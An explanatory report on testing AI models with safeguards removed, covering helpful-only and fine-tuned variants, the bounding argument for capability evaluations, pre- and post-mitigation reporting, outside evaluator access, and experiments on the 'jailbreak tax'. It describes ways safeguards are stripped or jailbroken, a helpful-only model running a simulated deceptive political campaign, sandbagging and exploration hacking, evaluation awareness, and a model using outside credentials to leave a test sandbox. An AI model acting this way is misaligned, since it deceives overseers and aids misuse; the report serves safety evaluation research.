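# Research access to AI models without safeguards, and how to predict what a jailbroken model will do

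## Safeguards, and the ways a model can be without them

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, in response to written instructions. Developers train these models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, and they put filters and monitoring around the ones they sell. Together, these protections are the model's safeguards. A user may get past them with a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a safeguarded model to give forbidden help, or by downloading a model and retraining it. To find out beforehand what could happen if safeguards fail, developers and some outside evaluators test unrestricted models, which run with some or all of their safeguards removed, switched off or defeated.

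Anthropic ran such a test before it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The task was to run a deceptive social media campaign over several simulated weeks to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate. The fully trained model refused, but a helpful-only version, built to comply with all requests, including harmful ones, carried out the task. It had tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking results, and it faced obstacles such as account bans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's safety tests, gives a median score of 29.5 out of 32 over eight attempts at the hardest level. On a second campaign, designed to inflame divisions between demographic groups, the median was 28.5.

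The refusal and the score only partly show what a jailbroken Mythos 5.1 could do for a propagandist. The refusal shows how the model responds to a plain request but not how skilled it is, and the score measures the skill of a version that customers cannot buy. Anthropic left open whether the model could run such an operation on real people almost unsupervised, because it had come close to the test's maximum score and the targets were simulated users played by Claude.

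### The layers of safeguards

The first safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer trains it further to behave as an assistant, which includes declining certain requests. This changes the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the model includes the effects of that training.

A model can decline a request without simply saying no. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compares ordinary refusal training with training for "safe completions", in which the model gives whatever help is within safety limits, adds cautions or suggests an alternative. In controlled experiments, safe-completion training produced safer answers to dual-use requests, those with both legitimate and harmful purposes, and about equally safe answers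 to plainly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than those from refusal training.

Developers often reinforce this training with a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's first message. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included the company's refusal policy, because the model then reasoned explicitly about the policy.

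The next layer consists of classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, show how much can depend on them. Anthropic released both in November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology, so a tester who overlooked the switch would be scoring the wrong model. Early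 figures show about 55 percent fewer blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the change did not reduce robustness.

The outermost layer is the monitoring of accounts over time. A classifier assesses an exchange as it happens, while monitoring can detect a pattern across many exchanges and lead the developer to suspend a user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists several broader protections alongside real-time classifiers: threat intelligence, access controls for customers exempt from some filters, payments to outsiders who report flaws, and a means of responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

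Classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they protect only models that people use through a website or API. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, usually has refusal training as its only safeguard.

Some developers also try to limit what a model is able to do, by removing harmful material from the text it first learns from. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science written for governments, describes this as promising, and apparently more effective against complex harms such as help with weapons than against simple ones such as offensive text. It also warns that developers can hardly be certain they have removed every instance from such large datasets. Where the filtering works, even a helpful-only version of the model should lack the harmful knowledge, which refusal training does not ensure.

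### Kinds of unrestricted model

"Without safeguards" can describe at least six different things.

| Kind of model | What differs from the released model | Who can normally obtain it | What it can stand in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Refusal training has not yet happened, nor has most training as an assistant | The developer; anyone, if the developer publishes it | The knowledge a model holds before safety training; a poor guide to how well it would carry out instructions |
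| Helpful-only model | Training favours compliance with every request | The developer; some outside evaluators, by agreement | A model whose refusals have failed completely |
| Released model with classifiers off | The filters are gone; refusal training stays | The developer; some evaluators; vetted customers, for certain filters | A commercial model after an attacker has got past the filters alone |
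| Fine-tuned model | Further training on chosen examples has altered the parameters | Anyone, for an open-weight model; otherwise the developer | What a skilled attacker could make of a downloaded or stolen model |
| Model with its refusals edited out | A direct change to the parameters suppresses refusals | Anyone, for an open-weight model | A downloaded model in the hands of a user with modest means |
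| Jailbroken released model | Only the input differs | Anyone with an account and a jailbreak that works | Actual misuse of a commercial service |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse, partly because developers use the word "safeguards" loosely. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model in one passage as having "no safeguards". Yet the same card reports a test in which Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent without the additional protections applied in production, received 61 malicious requests ten times each and refused 90.3 percent of the time. Switching off the filters had left the refusal training in place. The refusal rate also varies between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in the same kind of test, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A result from a model with "safeguards off" is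 therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were off.

Helpful-only models also differ from one another. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them as models that developers have trained further to answer any request, even a harmful one. Anthropic's cards define the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, but their descriptions of the influence campaign test use the phrase "reduced harmlessness training", which suggests that being helpful-only is a matter of degree. The training can also have side effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), another OpenAI paper, reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in 7 percent of cases on the paper's measure before the researchers trained it further.

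Few people outside the companies can check such things. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, note that leading developers widely use helpful-only models for internal testing but do not make them available to the research community. They therefore built helpful-only variants of open-weight models. Researchers can study these, but the findings may not hold for a larger commercial model.

How safeguards are removed affects the resulting model, even when the starting model is the same. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared two ways of removing refusals from open-weight models, fine-tuning and editing. On harmless general-knowledge questions, the fine-tuned models' answers typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals' answers, with a smaller loss in larger models. The edited models answered nearly as well as the originals. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned versions could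 have mistaken a weakness caused by fine-tuning for one in the original model.

### What a test can measure

Safety tests do not separate three questions that need different evidence: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards.

The first is capability. Testing it requires good tools, a model that does not refuse, and a tester who wants the model to succeed. The influence campaign score measures capability.

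A model's propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened test environment, and the model could solve most of them only by going outside the permitted area. Help Net Security reports that it used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The lower rate doesn't mean the newer model lost the skill. A propensity result also depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected it was being evaluated, which makes its behavior in ordinary use harder to predict.

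xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) keeps these two apart in its layout. It measures safety-relevant behaviour under the headings of malicious use and loss of control, and assesses dual-use capability separately.

Testing how well safeguards resist attack requires someone who tries to defeat them. A model's refusal of one plain request is little evidence that it would refuse a determined attacker's hundredth attempt.

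In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish both pre-mitigation evaluations, which test a model before its safeguards are in place, and post-mitigation evaluations, which test it afterwards. They had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they estimated the knowledge of four commercial models with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but it answered only 45 percent of the mild questions correctly. If their safeguards failed, o1 would therefore be more useful to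 an attacker than Gemini, a difference that compliance rates alone don't show. The models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds arbitrary, but the reasoning does not depend on either.

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing by people who play the attacker, can mean testing a model's safeguards or testing its capabilities. OpenAI uses the term only for stress-testing particular safeguards, and has a different name for sessions in which specialists probe what a model knows. In one such session, experts worked through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. Anthropic, by contrast, lists "third-party expert red teaming" among its sources of evidence on whether a model's capabilities cross a danger threshold. So a statement that outside red-teamers found nothing alarming could mean that the safeguards held, or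 that the model had little dangerous capability to begin with.

### Elicitation, and what a refusal hides

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability in a test. It includes giving the model better instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts, and, for dangerous subjects, removing its refusals. The most extreme form is adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on its own open-weight gpt-oss models to see whether a malicious actor could train them to reach what OpenAI classifies as "High" biological or cyber capability. Any score is a lower bound on what the model can do with at least that much help.

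Refusals make the bound nearly worthless, because most scoring treats a refused task the same as a failed one. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), some models refused almost everything that touched on harm, even requests to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers could not tell whether the underlying ability was intact or was behind what they call a "refusal gate".

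A simple formula in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* makes the point in numbers. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as

effective capability = compliance × accuracy

where compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers and accuracy is the share of test questions in the field that it gets right. Take two invented models. One complies 5 percent of the time and is 80 percent accurate; the other complies 10 percent of the time and is 40 percent accurate. Both score 0.04. Take the refusals away, so that compliance rises to 100 percent, and they score 0.8 and 0.4. Most of the open-weight models in the study scored below 0.05 on biology as released. Once the researchers had removed the safeguards, compliance rose sharply while accuracy held, and the larger the model, the higher the score. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a shorter account of the work, gives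 the name "safety gap" to this difference between what a model will refuse and what it can do.

Safeguards can also hide a commercial model's improvement from testers who have only ordinary access. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found the model somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests without safeguards, but about level with it when the safeguards were on.

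A safe completion is harder to detect than an outright refusal because it reads like an answer, and a tester who counts only refusals will record it as the model's best effort. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, is even harder to detect. Developers look for it in the transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, in which another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or half-hearted help. The sample included transcripts from a helpful-only version, so Anthropic did not assume that even that model was making a full effort.

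A test on one kind of unrestricted model may not predict what another kind will do. Developers mostly test helpful-only models and models with the filters off, while attackers use jailbroken models or open-weight models they have altered themselves. The developers' tests overstate the danger if a jailbreak makes a model's answers worse, and understate it if helpful-only training or poor elicitation holds the tested model back.

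The other question is who should run the tests. Developers currently decide, and they can let testers do anything from seeing the model's outputs to fully controlling its parameters. A company that tests alone is judging its own product, but sharing an unrestricted model gives each outsider a model that will help with harmful requests.

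## The arguments for and against testing without safeguards

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that it could not do some dangerous thing even if it were motivated to and nothing stopped it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper about models that manipulate people, calls this an inability argument. Refusals don't support the argument, because a jailbreak can remove them, so developers turn to tests of models without safeguards. The main critics accept that these tests are useful but dispute how much a model's failure at the dangerous task proves.

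### The bounding argument

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a completed task as conclusive evidence that the model can do at least that much. Testers have to check that the model really did the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

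A failure has two possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. The bounding argument tries to rule out poor testing as the explanation, in four steps:

1. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability. A model that fails may or may not have it.
2. A failure is stronger evidence if the testers had an advantage over anyone who will attack the model later, because an attacker would then have to succeed with less.
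3. A model that never refuses gives testers an advantage. They can put all their effort into the task, while an attacker must spend some on defeating the safeguards.
4. A jailbreak removes an obstacle and adds no skill. If the unrestricted model fails even under strong elicitation, a jailbroken copy should fail too.

Let T be the best success rate that testers reach with the unrestricted model on some dangerous task, and A the best rate that an attacker will reach with a jailbroken copy. The testers measure T and want to conclude that

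A ≤ T

so that if T is close to zero, A must be as well. As an example of "close", *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each task. If the attempts are independent, that takes about 4,600 attempts at each task without a single success.

Developers disagree about whether to treat the result of testing without safeguards as an upper or a lower bound. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing models without mitigations that suppress their abilities, to set an upper bound on risk. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, but it treats the score as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

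Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different quantities. No test shows the most that a model could ever do, but a test may show the most that a particular group of attackers will get out of it over a particular period. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the tester as a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the people it replaces. Barnett and Thiergart deny that any evaluation can establish a ceiling on capabilities. But they concede that misuse depends only on the abilities that people can draw out, so testers who are better at this than the attackers could in principle assess the risk. They think it extremely likely that current tests fall short of this.

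Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the inequality directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of a small open-weight model that developers or researchers had trained to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. On 64 of them, fine-tuning recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best attack through the model's input. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had kept secret from most of the team. The bound therefore usually held, but attacks through the input sometimes recovered more than fine-tuning did. It is not known whether the same proportions hold for large commercial models.

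A correct bound can also be unhelpful. If jailbreaking damages a model's answers, as some experiments have found, A may be far below T. A developer who treated T as a forecast would then restrict a model that few attackers could exploit.

### Four conditions, and how each can fail

The inequality holds only if the testers elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers do, the model does not deliberately underperform, testers and attackers have the same tools, and nobody retrains the model after testing.

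Whether the testers are good enough depends mostly on labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for and is probably more skilled. The same team would be a poor stand-in for a government. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers may not match a state's resources and cannot easily find out what those resources are, since the information is classified. They add that a state may not bother to get a model to do what its own experts can already do, at least until a model can do something new or do the same work much more cheaply.

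There is also no natural point at which to stop eliciting. Google DeepMind's paper considers requiring testers to put in more effort than an attacker would, but rejects this as probably too conservative and a poor use of safety work. It does not settle how much effort is right. OpenAI describes a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as a lower bound. An attacker with ten times the testers' budget could exceed T without any new method.

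Sandbagging is a different kind of failure, because it can mislead even skilled and well-funded testers. Helpful-only training should fix some forms of underperformance. Redwood Research expects it to remove a general reluctance to do harm if developers include some dangerous tasks in the training, because the reluctance will show up there and the training will correct it. But a model that held back only on a few strategically important tests might never show the behaviour during training. The training could even create the problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that training a model only against open refusals may leave it underperforming in ways that nobody sees.

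The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, so that training penalises poor performance. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how a model might resist this by recognising the purpose of the training and hiding its abilities throughout.

How likely any of this is remains uncertain. In its essay, Redwood Research doubted that earlier models could sandbag so selectively. In a more recent test, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples, which makes the good result harder to generalise. For misuse, sandbagging breaks the bound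 only if the model shows an attacker the skill it hid from the testers, because A would stay low if the model hid that skill from everyone.

The condition about tools is easier to check, and its failures are well documented. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws in a published benchmark. When a later project gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Removing refusals would not have revealed this difference, and fine-tuning might not have either. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that eliciting capabilities by fine-tuning does not estimate what a model gains from tools. Similarly, a model that falls just short on each part of a task might learn what it lacks from material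 an attacker puts in the prompt. This possibility weakens the fourth step of the argument, that a jailbreak adds no skill.

Retraining breaks the bound because the attacker is then using a different model from the one tested. While the parameters stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. Once the parameters are published or stolen, it can do neither. The attackers will have everything the testers had and more time, and Redwood Research says a developer probably cannot produce a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. A bound on a commercial model therefore depends on the developer's computer security. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the leading companies were far from secure against determined attempts at theft by states.

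### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Even a good test of the unrestricted model does not show whether the safeguards work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, sets out four combinations of results from tests with and without safeguards, and the decisions each supports. The last two columns of the table follow the paper's argument about what a reader loses when a company publishes only one of the two results.

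| What the tests find | What the developer can do | What the test without safeguards misses alone | What the test with safeguards misses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, strong safeguards | Sell access through an API; publishing the parameters is probably safe too | Whether the safeguards would hold for a more capable successor | That little harm would follow if they failed |
| Low ability, weak safeguards | Release may still be acceptable; improve the safeguards before the next, stronger model | That the safeguards need work | That the model's compliance does little damage for now |
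| High ability, strong safeguards | Sell restricted access; keep the parameters secret and well guarded; allow no customer fine-tuning until the safeguards are highly reliable | That restricted release may be possible | How much a jailbreak or a theft would give away |
| High ability, weak safeguards | Release in no form until the safeguards are stronger | That even restricted access is unsafe | How dangerous the model's compliance is |

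The test without safeguards is more useful for deciding on a release, because its result matters however strong the safeguards are. With strong safeguards, the result determines whether the developer can publish the parameters or only sell access, and with weak ones, whether it can release the model at all. The test with safeguards changes the decision mainly when the model's ability is high. For a model of low ability, it gives the developer early warning of safeguards that will fail on more capable models.

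That asymmetry bears on an objection that Bowen and colleagues take from the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. The objection is that a developer can stop testing once it has one sound argument, either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the released version reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide strategy, such as where to spend money on security and how to prepare for the worst case. This is a good reason for governments, and for a company planning its next model, to want both results. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer that has firmly established low ability may not need to show reliable refusal as well to justify the current release.

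The bounding argument bears on the word "firmly". Every "low ability" entry in the table rests on a test the model failed, and Bowen and colleagues cite Barnett and Thiergart's objection that such tests may badly underestimate a model. They answer that policymakers should treat the scores as lower bounds and leave a safety margin. That answer works if someone can say how large the margin should be, which is difficult when a score can jump from 5 to 71 percent with no change to the parameters. The problem most affects the advice on publishing parameters, because publication allows the kind of retraining that the bound does not cover. A developer would need to have fine-tuned the model for the dangerous task before relying on that advice.

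The thresholds need as much care. Under Bowen and colleagues' illustrative limit of 60 percent accuracy on chemistry questions, GPT-4o fell into the category of high ability and weak safeguards, and they would not release models in that category. Raising the limit to 80 percent put all four models they tested in the low-ability categories, and GPT-4o's compliance became a warning about its successors. They also call for separate tests of how well safeguards resist jailbreaks and tampering.

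Companies could meet these demands without publishing everything. A company could say only whether a model crossed a stated threshold and give the details in confidence to a government institute, which would publish a summary. Bowen and colleagues also want such institutes to test the unrestricted models themselves. They cite Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act as a precedent. It lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models through an API or other technical means, and obtain source code where necessary.

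### Should outsiders have access?

The simplest argument for outside testers is that they have less reason to want a particular answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists independence, meaning a lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer, among the distinctive strengths of third-party evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders bring different expertise and methods, which can expose blind spots. Outsiders can also repeat a company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to publish only its best-looking runs. Giving them more time and context would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

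To do this for dangerous abilities, outsiders need access that an ordinary account doesn't give, such as a helpful-only version of the model or one with its classifiers off. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access, because the tester sees only outputs and the developer keeps the parameters. An outsider can therefore run the central test of the bounding argument without having a copy of the model.

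Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but acknowledge that a tester might misuse the model, for example by asking a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack. They consider this danger manageable because companies can screen testers, give them temporary accounts with only the permissions they need, and keep records of what they do. Such measures would deter most insiders and identify many of the rest. Records can't stop a tester from using an answer they have already copied, so in the most dangerous fields companies have to rely mainly on screening. However, the testers are few and the company knows who they are, unlike the members of the public who can try jailbreaks on the released model.

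Leaks are a more common and well-founded concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that access could expose trade secrets, weaknesses in classifiers and, if it is deep enough, information that would help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Bowen and colleagues note that if a company makes a helpful-only version just for the tests, outside its normal training process, it has another dangerous model to guard even before testing begins. If an unrestricted model leaked, attackers would gain the same advantage as the testers.

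The best reply is that the model can stay with the developer while outsiders work through an API or on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues think legal and technical controls borrowed from other industries can deal with most of the remaining risk. Some of the more ambitious tools, such as secure enclaves that would allow deeper inspection without exposing the model, are not yet efficient enough for large computations. This argument is strongest for helpful-only access through an API and weakest for full white-box access. It also doesn't address theft from the developer, which has usually already made an unrestricted version for its own tests.

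A test can produce dangerous knowledge even if the model stays secure. Transcripts may contain information about particular pathogens, and a list of the requests that got past a classifier would help future attackers. Charnock and colleagues also raise this risk, and propose redacting whatever the conclusions do not depend on and restricting the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security. Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold would give more protection, but readers would then have to trust that the testers were competent, which leaves some of the reliance on trust that outside testing was meant to remove.

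Public arguments that developers can simply test for themselves are hard to find. OpenAI says that trusted third-party evaluations play a critical role, and Anthropic, in a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, urged governments to help measure serious risks, including through third parties. Still, there is a serious case for leaving testing to developers. A developer knows its model best and can test it for months. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who say that evaluators with so little time can often find only the obvious problems. If a test that finds nothing counts as evidence only when the elicitation was strong, such a result from a rushed outsider counts for less than one from the developer. Supervising outsiders also takes staff away from other safety work.

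These points support giving outsiders more time and information at least as much as they support leaving them out. Companies' own testing also has gaps. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an online essay with a discussion, includes the observation that companies sometimes have internal versions specialised for a field and do not seem to test them. Internal and external testing can also be combined. In one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This gave METR some benefit from OpenAI's longer tests, although METR had to rely on OpenAI's word.

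Protections against leaks also make evaluators less independent, which is the harder problem. An evaluator who depends on the company for access and has signed a confidentiality agreement has the kind of ties to it that the California report warns about. Government testers with a legal right of access avoid most of this problem, but private evaluators do not. Those who work without the company's permission have the most freedom, but their legal protection is currently uncertain.

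### The facts on which the dispute turns

The bounding argument depends most on how much ability a model keeps when someone jailbreaks it, because that determines how closely a high score without safeguards predicts what attackers will get. The prediction also assumes that removing refusals doesn't change the rest of the model's behaviour. If it makes the model more reckless or less competent, testers are partly measuring the effect of removing the refusals.

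For models whose parameters are public, the question is how much skill a determined user can add by retraining, and whether the developer's own fine-tuning before release adds as much. For commercial models, the question is how often the model succeeds at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts will probably show no successes in a test of a few hundred, but attackers can make millions of attempts.

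The dispute over access depends on weighing what outside testers have found that developers missed or did not publish against how often an unrestricted model, or knowledge gained from one, has escaped or caused harm. It also matters whether an outsider or the company had the model or knowledge at the time.

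## Experiments on how much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Early experiments suggested that a jailbroken model often loses much of its ability, but a more recent experiment on stronger models found much smaller losses.

### Why experimenters use harmless questions

The obvious experiment, jailbreaking a model and grading its answer to a harmful request, is hard to do well. Few graders have the expertise to judge whether a plan for a weapon would work, and a second AI model acting as judge may lack it too. Even an expert could not tell from the answer how much better the same model would have done without the jailbreak.

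Many researchers avoided the problem by counting any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading this was. They repeated an attack on GPT-4 that an earlier paper had credited with a 43 percent success rate. That paper had printed the opening of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues generated the answers in full, they found no usable information about explosives. They went on to build an automated grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1:

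score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. A vague, rambling answer therefore scores about as low as a refusal. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, the common method of searching for refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by an average of 0.48 on this scale, while the new grader overstated it by 0.01.

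Even a better grader can't tell whether a safeguarded model that answers badly is unwilling or unable to do better. Experimenters therefore turn to harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice biology. They ask each question normally, ask it again with the jailbreak applied, and compare the results. The loss is the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

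A model that normally gets 80 percent of the questions right, and 60 percent when jailbroken, pays a tax of 25 percent.

### Large losses in the early experiments

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less able as well as more willing, and they tested 37 attacks in two ways. In one experiment, they sent 313 forbidden requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model retrained not to refuse. A jailbreak can't make such a model more willing, so a change in the quality of its answers had to come from a change in ability. In the other, they used the same attacks to ask GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the attacks that most often overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

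The pattern is a tendency across attacks, and the measurements are fairly rough. With 171 questions and an accuracy of around 80 percent, chance can move one attack's score by about six percentage points either way. An attacker can also use different attacks for different requests. The best single attack on GPT-4o averaged 0.74 on the forbidden requests, but picking the best attack for each request raised the average to 0.95. However, Souly and colleagues selected easy requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score is weak evidence of ability on difficult work.

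Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "jailbreak tax" in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed questions that a model would refuse but that had definite right answers, so they made models treat an easily graded subject as forbidden. With Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open-weight models, they did this through standing instructions or further training. The 70-billion-parameter version then refused 99.6 percent of school mathematics questions under the instructions and 95.5 percent after the training.

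For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. They reworded math problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, and the model refused 92.8 percent of them. Odd wording might have caused mistakes, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

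They then tried eight attacks across five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The largest loss was 92 percent of a model's original accuracy. One attack reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91 percent, from its usual 94 percent to about 8 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost at most 26 percent of its accuracy. The wrong answers could look convincing. On a problem about drug traffickers' earnings, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

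Two results indicate that particular attacks, rather than refusal training, caused the loss of ability. After refusal training, the models did about as well as before on subjects they had not learned to refuse. And some attacks, including fine-tuning, got past the refusals with little or no loss of ability, so the ability must have survived the training.

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's ability. They also found that, for most attacks, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters lost about the same amount of ability. From these results, a developer might have expected its next model to lose as much ability as its last.

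Anthropic's researchers were still measuring large losses in early 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other, so the model lost 56 and 34 percent of its original accuracy. Each question has four answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent, not far below the lower result. The paper argued that the wide gap between the two attacks meant attackers could probably develop new ones that reduced accuracy less.

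### Smaller losses in stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers tried 28 attacks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They tested Opus 4.6 again with its thinking, the reasoning it does before it answers, set to the maximum. Most of the attacks came from experienced testers, either outsiders whom Anthropic pays to report flaws or specialist red-teaming organisations, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers.

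The questions came from five benchmarks, mostly in biology. The table shows percent accuracy on three of them before and after jailbreaking, averaged over the attacks. The last column shows the average tax on all five. Zhu and colleagues report the top and bottom figures in that column, and the four between them are calculated from their published accuracies.

| Model | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP Bio) | DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | Average tax |
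|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 7.7% |

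A tax that falls as models get stronger adds to the advantage that stronger models already have. Suppose a weak model normally scores 60 percent on a test and a strong one scores 90 percent. With Haiku's tax, the weak model's jailbroken score is 60 × (1 − 0.331), or about 40 percent. With the tax of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the strong model's jailbroken score is 90 × (1 − 0.077), or about 83 percent. The jailbroken strong model still scores well above the weak model's normal 60 percent, and the gap between the two models has grown from 30 percentage points to 43.

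Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. For questions like these, an attacker would usually do better by jailbreaking a strong model than by using a weak one that needs no jailbreak.

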